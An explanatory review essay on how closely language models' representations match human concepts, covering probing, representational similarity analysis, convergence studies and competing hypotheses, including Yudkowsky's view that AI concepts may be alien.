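# How closely language models trained on human text match human concepts

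## What it means for a language model to share human concepts

A language model is a neural network that computes the probability of each possible continuation of a text. Large models learn from trillions of words, most of them written by people. People use concepts to choose their words. For example, they call some things birds and others tools, and they treat a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin. Cognitive scientists and AI researchers disagree about whether a network that learns to predict such text also learns to categorize things as its writers do. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because "sharing a concept" can mean several things, some of which can be true of a model when others are not.

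### Base models and what post-training changes

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text. A token is the unit of text the model reads and predicts, often a word or a piece of one. The network turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and recomputes that vector in each layer using the tokens that came before. The vector at a given layer is the model's representation of the word or passage at that point. The network uses the last layer's output to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

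At each position in the corpus, the training program computes the surprisal of the token that came next, which is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. A token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. The program then adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the average surprisal. The training objective has no term for birds, truth or helpfulness. If a base model has a concept of a bird, that is because the concept lowers surprisal or comes along with something else that does.

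The RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, part of a course on training language models, gives the usual amount of training text as 5 to more than 50 trillion tokens. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, list its contents: mostly web pages, with textbooks, academic papers, computer code and some synthetic text. Developers often add a last stage, "mid-training", on a smaller selection of better text. The description "trained only on human text" is therefore only approximately true of a recent base model, because some of the text is synthetic and developers have influenced the selection.

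A base model continues text, so it may not answer a question. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on post-training, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model may follow with "What is the capital of Germany?", as in a list of quiz questions. *The RLHF Book* shows Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model, completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues straight on to who was governor of Florida.

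Post-training turns such a predictor into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model still predicts tokens, but in examples that pair an instruction with a good response. As Chan and colleagues explain, only the response tokens count towards the error. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, this training changes all the model's parameters and shifts the next-token probabilities towards following instructions. Next, in preference tuning, developers collect pairs of responses, mark the one that people prefer, and train the model to make it more probable relative to the other. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, instruction tuning corrects the model token by token, while preference training scores whole responses and also supplies examples of what to avoid. Many developers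 add reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known answer.

Many studies of concepts put questions to assistants rather than base models, which are awkward to question. Chan and colleagues argue that a base model's output is not an attempt at a correct answer, since its training rewards only the likeliest continuation. That continuation can be wrong even when the training text is good and most of its answers are correct, they argue, because good textbooks also print wrong answers on purpose to explain the mistake. They found such passages in an open training corpus. A base model that completes a multiple-choice question with a wrong option may be accurately reproducing that pattern.

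They make this argument about research on reasoning, where correctness is the standard. It has less force for concepts, where the question is which human distinctions shape the model's predictions, because likely continuations are evidence of those distinctions. It is still a reason not to treat a base model's reply to "How typical a bird is a penguin?" as its considered rating. Similarly, a finding about an assistant's answers does not automatically hold for the base model it was built from.

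### Concepts, categories and ontologies

Most cognitive scientists take concepts to be mental representations. On this view, the concept of a bird is something in a thinker's head that stands for birds and can be combined with other concepts, as in the thought that birds fly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) calls this the default position and describes two alternatives. The first treats concepts as abilities, so having the concept of a cat means being able to tell cats from other things and draw the right inferences about them. The second treats concepts as abstract objects, the meanings of words. Someone who takes concepts to be abilities will look first at a language model's behavior, while someone who takes them to be representations will want to examine the model's internal workings.

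The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes a concept from the information associated with it, which some philosophers call a conception. Two people can both have the concept of a bird even if one knows far more about birds. Nearly everything researchers compare between people and models belongs to the conception, such as what is associated with birds, how typical a bird a penguin is, and what follows from something being a bird.

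A category is the set of things that a concept picks out. According to the classical theory, people sort things into categories using definitions, such as "a bachelor is an unmarried man." Such definitions proved hard to find, and they don't explain a well-established finding about typicality, which is how good an example of its category people judge an item to be. People judge apples to be more typical fruit than plums, say apples have more of the features common to fruit, and are quicker to confirm that apples are fruit. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch explained typicality using prototypes, which are sets of properties that members of a category usually have. A penguin has enough of the properties of birds to count as one, but it lacks some of the usual ones, most notably flight.

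A concept includes more than a sense of which examples are typical. Most people, including children, say that a dog is still a dog after a surgeon has altered it to look like a raccoon. They rely on a rough theory of what makes an animal the kind it is. Many psychologists now accept that people store prototypes, remembered examples and theories like this one side by side, and use whichever suits the situation. A model that perfectly reproduced human typicality ratings would therefore match only one part of human concepts.

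People do not all have the same concepts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites the distinction between cutting and breaking, which seems obvious to English speakers but is not universal across cultures. In practice, "human concepts" in a study means norms, which are published averages of the ratings or responses that a particular group of people gave for many words.

In philosophy, ontology is the study of what exists and how it divides into kinds. Writers on AI use the word for a property of an agent. LessWrong's *Ontology*, an entry on a discussion site for AI safety and rationality, defines an agent's ontology as the collection of sets into which it groups possible objects, and the definition can be extended to properties, relations and events. Two people can talk about chairs without trouble because their sets of chairs overlap almost entirely. The worry about AI is that a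 system might group things differently and so behave in surprising ways, even where it uses the same words. A language model's ontology is the set of categories and relations that organise its representations and predictions. Researchers cannot read these directly from the network, so they infer them from several kinds of measurement, which test different things.

### Grouping, internal structure and output

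A language model can group items as people do, with robins and penguins in one group and hammers and saws in another. It can also match the internal structure of human concepts, which includes how near items lie to each other and to the centre of their group, and how the groups relate (birds lie closer to bats than to hammers). Its output can match too, if it mentions the same properties that people do when they talk or write about robins.

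A model can sort every bird correctly and still represent the penguin as the most typical one. It can also judge similarities much as people do but, when writing about robins, mention properties that few people would bring up. Conversely, a model that has learned the stock phrases about robins could write just what people write, even if its representations are arranged very differently from human concepts.

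In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) measured grouping and internal structure separately. They digitised three classic sets of human ratings, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, and took the vectors for the same words from more than 40 models, ranging from static word vectors of the 2010s to large next-token predictors such as the Llama and Qwen families. For grouping, they used a clustering program to divide the vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories, then scored the overlap between the two on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identity. For internal structure, they measured how closely each item's vector points in the same direction as its category's vector, such as "robin" and "bird", and correlated the results with people's ratings of how typical each item is of its category. The models matched people much better on grouping than on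 internal structure.

The clustering test gives the program part of the human answer, because the researchers fix the number of clusters in advance and so determine how finely it divides the vectors. A good score shows that the model's vectors divide well along human lines, but not whether those divisions are more important in the model than coarser or finer ones.

### How researchers measure a match

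The most direct way to compare a model's concepts with people's is to collect ratings. People rate on a scale how typical a penguin is as a bird, or how similar a hammer is to a saw, and a researcher asks an assistant the same question. With a base model, it is safer to read the answer from the probabilities of the next word, though this takes care. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) used questions with two possible answers. He asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the results, because the order alone changed the answers. He also excluded from his main comparisons any case in which the two answer words together received less than 30 per cent of the model's probability.

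Odd-one-out tasks measure similarity without rating scales, which people use in different ways. A participant sees a robin, a penguin and a hammer and picks the one that does not belong. Choosing the hammer counts as evidence that robin and penguin are alike, and repeating this over many trials with different third items gives a similarity score for each pair. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews a study by Du and colleagues with 4.7 million such choices over 1,854 objects, made by people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, a model that also takes images. These objects form about a billion possible triples, so the choices cover less than half a per cent of them. Du and colleagues therefore fitted a 66-dimensional space to each set of choices, and the models' spaces aligned strongly with the human one. The result is based on the answers of two assistants,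 so it does not show how their base models would have done.

In property generation, a person or model freely lists properties of a concept, and researchers count how often each one appears. Both kinds of list are selective. People mention a robin's red breast but hardly ever its liver, though they know it has one. A model and a person may therefore list different properties even when they represent the concept in the same way.

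Other methods examine the model's internal representations. A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a property from these representations. The simplest kind multiplies each number in a word's representation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability, for example that the word names an animal. The researcher trains the probe on some words and tests it on others. If it succeeds on the new words, the representations contain the information in a form that simple arithmetic can extract. Good practice includes comparing the probe with a simpler baseline. Laubrock compared his probes with classifiers that saw only the letters and words of the text, to find out how much the model had added.

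A probe finds only what the researcher has thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders start without a list of properties. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits the vector h into a much larger set of features z, of which few are active at once, and then rebuilds the vector from them. In the standard form that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give in their survey, training minimises

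‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where D(z) is the rebuilt vector. The left-hand term penalises errors in the rebuilding and the right-hand term penalises activity in the features, with λ setting the balance. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most and give it a name.

Barez and colleagues give several reasons for caution in reading the resulting list of features as a list of the model's concepts. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10 to 50 per cent of the features may almost never become active. Training twice on the same data from different random starting points can yield substantially different features. In a problem called "absorption", a feature for words that start with S may not activate on the word "short" because a feature specific to "short" activates in its place. If a "bird" feature failed to activate on "robin" for the same reason, a careless reader would conclude that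 the model does not classify robins as birds, when the autoencoder had caused the gap.

### A worked example

Vectors from two systems rarely allow direct comparison, since they differ in length and their axes mean different things. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) gets round this by comparing similarities. A researcher takes a fixed set of items, computes the similarity of every pair within each system, and correlates the two lists. Suppose that people and a model yield these values for four words (the numbers are invented):

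| Pair | Human similarity | Model similarity | Human rank | Model rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hammer–saw | .90 | .70 | 1 | 1 |
| robin–penguin | .80 | .60 | 2 | 2 |
| penguin–hammer | .10 | .10 | 3 | 6 |
| penguin–saw | .08 | .15 | 4 | 5 |
| robin–hammer | .05 | .20 | 5 | 4 |
| robin–saw | .04 | .25 | 6 | 3 |

Both people and the model clearly separate birds from tools. The lowest similarity within a group is .80 for people and .60 for the model, and no pair across the groups exceeds .25. The rank correlation uses the squared difference between each pair's rank for people and its rank for the model. These squares add up to 0 + 0 + 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20. With six pairs, the correlation is 1 − (6 × 20) / (6 × 35), or 0.43, where 1 would mean identical order and 0 no relation.

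The correlation is modest even though the groups match, because four of the six pairs run across the groups and the model ranks those four in exactly the reverse of the human order. People place the penguin slightly closer to the tools than the robin is, whereas the model places the robin closer. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which uses the similarities themselves instead of their ranks, is 0.97 on the same figures because the wide gap between .25 and .60 dominates it. An RSA score can therefore be high when the model and people share little more than the grouping, or low even when they share it, so readers need to know which correlation the researchers used and how many of the pairs lie within categories.

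Whether a correlation of 0.43 is low depends on how well people agree with each other. The human similarity ratings for robin–hammer and robin–saw differ by one hundredth, and a second group of participants might easily reverse their order. Researchers measure this agreement, called the human ceiling, by splitting the participants into two groups and checking how well one group's ratings predict the other's. If the groups correlated at only 0.50, a model at 0.43 would be nearly as close to people as people are to one another, but if they correlated at 0.95, the model would be far off. Without the ceiling, researchers can't tell whether a low correlation means that the model differs from people or that the ratings are mostly noise.

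### Why a readable property may go unused

A model's vector at each position contains thousands of numbers, and later layers may not use all the information in it. A probe can find information that those layers ignore, because the researcher trains it on the right answers to find whichever weighting of the numbers separates them. For instance, a probe might easily extract the number of letters in "robin" from the vector, even if that information has no effect on which word the model predicts after "The robin can".

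*Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical paper, holds that a genuine representation must carry information and that the model must be able to use it, and offers probing as a simple test of both conditions. But a test that the model can use the information doesn't show that it does. *What do your logits know?* (2026) says that probing measures "information availability in a representation, not causal use". *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review, had already objected that researchers drew several different conclusions from good probe results, including conclusions about how a network does its task, and that probing supports some of them better than others. To show that a model uses a representation, a researcher has to change it while the model is running, or replace it with one from another run, and see whether the output changes.

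Laubrock tested six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their post-trained versions, on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". In every model, probes could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly. Several base models nevertheless gave answers that did not reflect this distinction, and post-training corrected them. When the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training made their answers worse on average, although probes again separated the texts well.

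He also checked where base and post-trained versions differ. Probes trained on one version worked nearly as well on the other while the model was processing the text, but they did much worse in the upper layers at the position where the answer forms. On many of the texts, the probes were already at their maximum score, which would have hidden small changes, and by a different measure the Gemma 3 models changed noticeably even while processing the text. The probes also tested for truth and authorship, not typicality. Still, the results suggest, as a rough rule, that researchers can probably learn something about a base model from an assistant's representations of a word, but much less from the assistant's answers.

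There are three main views on whether language models share human concepts. The first is that a model learns human concepts from text, because predicting what people write requires drawing the distinctions that people draw. The second is that the model forms its own concepts, which help it predict text and only partly overlap with human ones. The third is that the model represents human-like concepts but does not use them when it generates text.

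## The view that text passes human concepts on to the model

Supporters of this view argue that people's word choices reflect their concepts. Someone who writes "robin" has already classified the thing as a bird, and is more likely to mention nests and wings in the next few sentences than handles and blades. Over trillions of words, such choices form a statistical record of how people categorize things. A network must learn much of that record to predict the next token well, so it should pick up human categories even without labeled examples.

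### How word statistics carry categories

The idea goes back to the 1950s, when the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth argued that the contexts a word occurs in are a guide to its meaning. The distributional hypothesis, as linguists now call it, holds that words used in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. "Robin" and "sparrow" both occur near "nest", "egg" and "song", so a program that only counts neighbouring words will group them without being told that both are birds.

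Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, work out the mathematics for a simplified case. Their learner receives two observations, such as two words, and has to decide whether they occurred close together or came from random places. It gives each word a vector. It does best at the task when the product of two words' vectors equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information (PMI):

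PMI(a, b) = log₂ [P(a | b) / P(a)]

Here P(a) is the overall frequency of word a, and P(a | b) is its frequency near word b. Suppose "nest" makes up one word in 10,000 overall but one in 100 near "robin" (the numbers are invented). The ratio is 100, so the PMI is about 6.6 bits. If "nest" is no more common near "hammer" than elsewhere, their PMI is 0. "Sparrow" and "robin" have similar PMIs with "nest", "hammer" and thousands of other words, so their vectors must have similar products with the vectors for those words. If those words are varied enough, the vectors for "sparrow" and "robin" must be close together. Words that have similar PMIs with other words therefore form clusters, many of which are categories that people would recognise.

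The proof does not cover base models, because they predict the next token from a long, ordered passage instead of judging pairs. Huh and colleagues cite other research suggesting that predictive learners also pick up these co-occurrences. Unlike a counting program, a base model can also use the rest of the sentence to distinguish a "bat" that is an animal from one that is a piece of sports equipment, and represent the word differently in each case.

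Huh and colleagues also tested the idea on colour, using a method from an earlier study. They found that the distances between language models' vectors for colour words resembled the distances people perceive between the colours. They got roughly the same layout by counting which colours occur together in photographs. The language models were related to base models but trained to fill in missing words or match sentences rather than to predict the next token. Still, the result shows that text can preserve some of the structure of a sense that the model lacks.

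### Two stronger claims

The distributional hypothesis is about text and the people who write it. It could be true even if human categories were arbitrary, as long as people used their words consistently. Two other claims often come up with it in discussions of AI, and both are also about the world.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the structure of the world leads learners to certain concepts. He argues that most details of a thing make no difference at a distance. A container of gas holds an enormous number of molecules, but someone across the room can predict nearly all of its effects on other objects from its volume, temperature and pressure. Wentworth suggests that most physical systems have compact summaries like this, that many different kinds of learner will find roughly the same ones, and that people use these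 as concepts in everyday thought and language. If he is right, a system that had never read human text might still form something close to our concept of a tree.

Huh and colleagues' Platonic representation hypothesis, named after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances, holds that as AI models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from text or images. Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect this. Each added task rules out some representations, so few can serve many tasks at once. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best one that remains. Training also tends to favour simple solutions, which discourages a large network from settling on a needlessly elaborate one.

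These claims differ most in what they imply about a learner that has never been trained on human text. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, such a learner should still acquire many human concepts. If the Platonic hypothesis is true, it should become more like other capable models as it improves. The distributional hypothesis implies nothing about such a learner.

### How far models converge

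Huh and colleagues compared language models with vision models using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They gave each picture to a vision model and its caption to a language model. For each pair, they found the ten nearest pictures according to the vision model and the ten nearest captions according to the language model, and measured what fraction of the ten matched. Language models that predicted text better scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Neighbours chosen at random would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates weak alignment or strong alignment obscured by noise.

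Part of the trend in other studies came from how similarity was measured. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that many similarity scores rise with the length of the vectors, even for unrelated models. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, which makes a high score by chance more likely. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the items many times, so that captions no longer matched their pictures, and counting only the part of a score above what shuffled data could reach. After this correction, the convergence largely disappeared from measures that compare the whole arrangement of items, but the agreement about which items are neighbours remained.

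*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changes two things at once, because the whole-arrangement measures also depend on exact distances and the neighbour measure does not. The paper introduces a measure of the whole arrangement that doesn't depend on exact distances. It joins all the items into a single tree using the shortest possible links, then counts how many links two models share. More capable models shared more links, even after the correction for chance. When the lengths of the links also had to agree, the scores fell and the trend flattened. Models seem to converge much more on which things go together than on how far apart they are.

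Even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbour may be another car in both the vision model and the language model because nothing closer is available. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, increased the collection to 15 million. The nearest neighbour may then be a car in the same pose in the vision model, but a caption naming the same make in the language model. The agreement score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, whereas pairs of models of the same type stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. Agreement between text and images was stable only when the neighbourhood was set to 1 per cent of the collection, so that both grew together.

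Koepke and colleagues also repeated the original test with newer language models. The earlier trend, in which stronger models aligned better with vision, did not hold when they measured strength by tests of reasoning and knowledge. Leaving out all post-trained models made no difference. The trend partly continued when they ranked the models by tasks close to next-token prediction.

Their results on fine detail are more favourable to the claim about text. They gave language models long captions of thousands of photographs, sorted into classes of object, and compared the similarities within each class. Six language models from different families ordered these similarities almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Language and vision models agreed on the full ordering only 51 to 58 per cent as much as vision models agreed with one another. Longer captions helped only up to a few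 hundred words. The language models were all given the same captions, which may account for some of their agreement. But a common reality can't by itself explain structure that language models share with each other and not with vision models given the same scenes. Similar training text is a more likely source, along with similar network designs.

### Base models compared with people

None of these comparisons involves human judgments. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared base models directly with people. Its task suits base models because they only have to continue a pattern. The model reads a few descriptions, each followed by the word described, and then a new description for which it must supply the word. After "Earth's natural satellite", for example, the right continuation is "moon". Llama 3 70B,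 the main model in the study, gave exactly the right word for 79.5 per cent of object descriptions after one example and 89.5 per cent after 24.

Xu and colleagues checked whether the model was just looking up answers among the examples. They included the test description itself as an example, but with a wrong label such as a random string. When this was the only example, the model repeated the wrong label. As they added correct examples of other concepts, the model gave the right word more often, so it was using what those examples showed about the task to override the wrong label.

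They then used the model's representation of each description to measure how similar the concepts were, and compared those similarities with human data. The table compares the results with those from two older kinds of word vector: FastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, and sense vectors, which give each meaning of a word its own.

| Test | Llama 3 70B | Sense vectors | FastText |
|---|---|---|---|
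| Correlation with human similarity ratings of word pairs | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Human odd-one-out choices predicted | 52.4% | 49.7% | 43.5% |
| Objects assigned to the category people gave them | 90.6% | 85.1% | 77.9% |

The odd-one-out result is less impressive than the others. Guessing would predict a third of people's choices, and the human ceiling is 67.7 per cent. Llama covers about 56 per cent of the distance between chance and that ceiling, while the sense vectors cover 48 per cent. People chose from pictures, while the model read only descriptions. It erred most often where people seemed to have chosen by colour or texture.

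The model did better on ratings of particular properties, such as how fast different animals are. Across 52 combinations of category and property, its median correlation with human ratings was 0.82, compared with 0.95 between two halves of the human raters. It was worst at rating clothes by age.

Xu and colleagues also used Llama's representations to predict brain activity in people looking at pictures of the same objects. The predictions succeeded across much of the visual cortex, particularly in areas that respond to categories such as faces, bodies and places. In the early visual areas, which process simpler features of an image, vectors built from human similarity judgments explained activity that Llama's representations did not. This fits the errors on colour and texture.

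Du and colleagues studied odd-one-out choices by people and two assistants, and reached a compatible result using a different method. As Ramidi and Scharp describe it, the method accounts for the choices by giving each object a non-negative weight, usually close to zero, on each dimension of a fitted space. Many of the models' dimensions had a recognisable theme, such as animals or fine-grained patterns. The models' spaces aligned with the human one and with activity in brain areas that respond selectively to faces and places. Xu and colleagues' results are still the better evidence about what text alone can teach a base model.

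*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov et al., 2026) also provides evidence for much more abstract concepts. The researchers chose 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception, and had language models write roughly 2,000 stories for each pair. They subtracted a model's average vector for the stories about deception from its average for those about honesty, which gives a direction in the model's representations. They did this in three base models and their post-trained versions. The directions picked out passages that expressed the right concept, in ordinary web text for the base models and in real chats for the post-trained versions. Adding a direction to a post-trained model's vectors also pushed its answers towards that concept, though the researchers did not test this in the base models. Because they chose the concepts beforehand, their result shows that a great many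 human distinctions can be recovered from a base model, but not how prominent those distinctions are among the ones the model makes.

### How context moves a concept

People adjust their concepts to the situation. For example, a piano is a musical instrument to a pianist and a heavy piece of furniture to someone carrying it upstairs. A model that has learned human concepts from text should also adjust its concepts in some organised way. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, looked for this flexibility in 23 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

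They placed about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence, "Thinking of the following concept: w.", where w stands for the word. They then placed each word in five other sentences that direct attention to its category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes or general knowledge about it. The displacement of a word is the difference between its vectors in the two sentences:

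φ(w, τ) = r(w, τ) − r(w, τ₀)

where r is the model's vector for the word, τ₀ the neutral sentence and τ one of the others. If context did the same thing to every word, all the displacements would point in one direction. In fact no single direction accounted for more than about 15 per cent of their variation.

Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less, and words that people rate as concrete, such as "carpet", moved in more uniform directions than abstract words such as "belief". These correlations were modest, roughly 0.2 to 0.4 in size, but they appeared in all four models Hu and colleagues report in detail.

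As in RSA, Hu and colleagues compared two models through the similarities within each, here between the displacements of every pair of words. Their measure of agreement runs from 0 to 1. They adapted Gröger and colleagues' correction for chance. They shuffled the words in one model 200 times, so that its displacement for "carpet" might line up with the other model's displacement for "belief", and recalculated the agreement each time. From these results they set a threshold γ that chance would rarely exceed. The corrected score is

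(observed − γ) / (maximum − γ)

or zero if the observed score is below γ. With an invented threshold of 0.2, for instance, an observed score of 0.6 becomes 0.5.

Qwen2.5-32B had the best score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and general knowledge. Among the other models, those with higher MMLU scores agreed more closely with Qwen2.5-32B (r = 0.78). The correlation between agreement and model size was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. This seems to support the Platonic idea that models converge as they become more capable, whatever their size.

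The evidence for that is weaker than 23 models would normally provide. Six have no MMLU score, and the reference model is not compared with itself, which leaves 16. Five of these belong to the reference model's own family, and three others are reduced versions of a single larger model. Even if all 16 were independent, the true correlation between size and agreement could plausibly be as high as 0.7. On a second measure, which compares the main directions of displacement, agreement correlated with size at 0.67 and with MMLU at 0.81. Hu and colleagues add that better models may simply have had better training data.

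A further test, by Hu and colleagues, does not depend on the ranking of models. They found which words moved in ways similar to a given word in Qwen2.5-7B. They then predicted the given word's displacement in a different model by averaging the other words' displacements there, giving more weight to the more similar words. These predictions were consistently better than those made with shuffled similarity weights.

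They also found that language models' concept spaces agreed with one another much more than with fixed word vectors, and concluded that the shared structure goes beyond co-occurrence. But fixed vectors capture only some of the statistics of text, so a supporter of the distributional hypothesis can accept the result and say that base models have learned the rest of those statistics.

### From agreement between models to agreement with people

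Hu and colleagues' measures contain no human data except the concreteness ratings. They show that different base models treat concepts similarly, but models that learn from much the same web pages could do so even if they all differed from human concepts in the same ways. In some comparisons, models resemble one another more than they resemble people.

A model can also resemble another model that matches people fairly well without matching people itself. If a reference model's similarities correlate at 0.6 with people's, and a second model's correlate at 0.8 with the reference model's, the second model's correlation with people could be anything from 0 to 0.96. Xu and colleagues found that more accurate models have concept spaces closer to Llama 3 70B's, but their main comparisons with people all use Llama itself. The other models may be converging on the part of Llama's structure that people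 share, or on the part that people don't.

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, argues that if brains share the representation that models are converging on, then whatever makes them converge, such as scale or training, should also bring models closer to brains.

Vision models offer a partial test. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) broke down the object similarities of 162 such models into 50 dimensions each and checked which dimensions recurred in other models. Models with more of the widely shared dimensions predicted human similarity judgments better. People also found the shared dimensions easier to interpret. They could see no theme in 78 per cent of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4 per cent of the most shared. So agreement between models can be a sign of agreement with people. However,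 the dimensions peculiar to one model contributed just as much to its similarities as the shared ones did. Neither size nor performance explained which models had more shared dimensions, which counts against the reasons Huh and colleagues give for convergence.

Even if models and people agree, it does not follow that the world dictates their concepts. Ramidi and Scharp accept that representations learned from text, images, sound and brain recordings have a common structure, but reject the conclusion that it is the structure of reality. It could come from the algorithms that produce the vectors, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth, where people gathered all the data. Huh and colleagues themselves mention another possibility, that researchers prefer designs that behave like people and drop the others.

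Base models are poor evidence of whether the world alone would lead a learner to human concepts, because people wrote nearly all of their training text. English speakers distinguish cutting from breaking but not every culture does, so if a base model makes the distinction, the world alone can hardly explain why. Learners that use no text are a better test. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports signs that models trained to predict changes in a visual environment converge, though their architecture limits how far. However, those models were learning about the same environment, so their agreement does not show that they would also agree with people.

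The distributional hypothesis is enough to support the claim that base models acquire human concepts. Whether the natural abstraction hypothesis is also true matters most where people write little, or write in ways that do not reflect how they think. If the structure of the world leads learners towards human concepts, a model might form them from little evidence. If models get human concepts only from text, they can match them only as well as the written record allows, and we would expect Llama's difficulty with colour and texture. A supporter of natural abstraction could reply that no learner can form a concept from information it never receives.

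## The view that the model forms concepts of its own

Training scores a base model only on the probabilities it gives to tokens, not on how it arrives at them. Suppose two networks both give "nest" a probability of one half after "The robin built its". The first has classed the robin as a bird and linked birds with nests, while the second has only stored the fact that "nest" often follows "robin" and "built". Both predict equally well here, so training on this sentence does not favour the first. Training on other sentences might, because a network with the category "bird" should predict better when a sentence is about a bird that the corpus rarely mentions. People who expect models to form their own concepts accept that training favours sets of concepts that carry over to new sentences, but they see no reason why the best such set should be the human one.

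*LLM cognition is probably not human-like* (2023), a post on LessWrong, argues that a system can predict a process well without working like it. A programmer can work out what a short Python program will print without translating it into machine code and executing the instructions one at a time, as a computer does. A network might likewise predict what people write without thinking as they do. Its training text records human thoughts but not the thinking that produced the text.

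The post applies this to mistakes. Language models often make the mistakes a distracted person might, but this doesn't show that the causes are the same, because a wrong answer can come about in many ways and two systems of similar skill will often produce similar errors. Readers objected. One listed more than a dozen studies that found similarities between language models and the brain, and the post's author replied that these concern the brain's language areas and leave out the rest of human thinking. Another proposed teaching a person and an untrained network the same unfamiliar sequence, to see whether the same parts surprised both. The author doubted that any comparison of errors could settle the question unless researchers also examined how each system produced them.

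Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, made a small examination of this kind by comparing two small base models, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M. They looked up the probabilities each model gave to people's completions of 3,085 sentence beginnings, and the two models' probabilities correlated at 0.92. The researchers then worked out what each model would have predicted if it had stopped at an earlier layer. In Pythia, the people's answers gained probability gradually from layer to layer, whereas in GPT-2 their probability changed sharply at the very end. This difference may reflect the method more than the models, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens, while Pythia uses two, and this affects what an early layer seems to predict. Still, the result is a reason not to infer a shared process from similar predictions.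 Neither model matched people nearly as well as it matched the other, and the best correlation with the share of people who gave each answer was 0.45.

### Yudkowsky's position

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, has stated an extreme form of this view. In a list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to be catastrophic, he wrote that the contents of GPT-3, an early large language model, are "very likely, incredibly alien". Wentworth quotes the passage in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) and guesses that most of their disagreement about AI stems from Yudkowsky's rejection of the natural abstraction hypothesis. He gives Yudkowsky a 10 to 20 per cent chance of being right to reject the hypothesis.

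Yudkowsky's reply in the comments under the post is more qualified. He expects some overlap in concepts that serve only to predict the natural world, and would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects less overlap in concepts tied to action, and least in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own workings. His example is "easy to understand", a concept people have because understanding takes them effort. An AI may have nothing that corresponds to effort, so it might sort problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them, and have no category that matches ours. He allows that a match might turn up even here.

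He considers human values heavily reflective, along with corrigibility, the property of accepting correction from people. These are the concepts he most wants an AI to share and least expects it to have, so a partial overlap does not reassure him. He also worries that developers may be unable to make an AI pursue a chosen aim even if it has the right concept of that aim, and he suspects that this accounts for more of the disagreement. Wentworth doubted that, because he does not expect ordinary training to make an AI pursue a chosen aim either.

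Other readers questioned how sharply reflective concepts can be separated from other concepts. Someone had offered "marriage" as an example of a non-reflective concept. A reader pointed out that after a divorce and an annulment, a Catholic priest may say the couple were never married while everyone else says they were, so the answer depends on who is judging. Another asked whether two people should also misunderstand each other, since their brains differ. Someone replied that people share roughly the same brain design, whereas an AI would differ from them in its design, senses and means of acting. That makes the problem one of degree, and nobody in the discussion could say how large a difference would be too large.

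Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with future systems that plan and act. A base model does neither, so his category of action concepts doesn't fit it well. But his reply implies that concepts of natural things, such as birds and electrons, should match human ones most closely, and notions like effort least closely. Researchers could look for this pattern in a base model.

### Whether the world settles which concepts to use

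One argument against the natural abstraction hypothesis is that more than one set of concepts can fit the world. According to *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on a University of Chicago site about existential risk, there may be many workable ways to divide up reality, and the way people do it may reflect their needs and the structure of their brains. If so, a learner with different needs has no particular reason to divide it up the same way.

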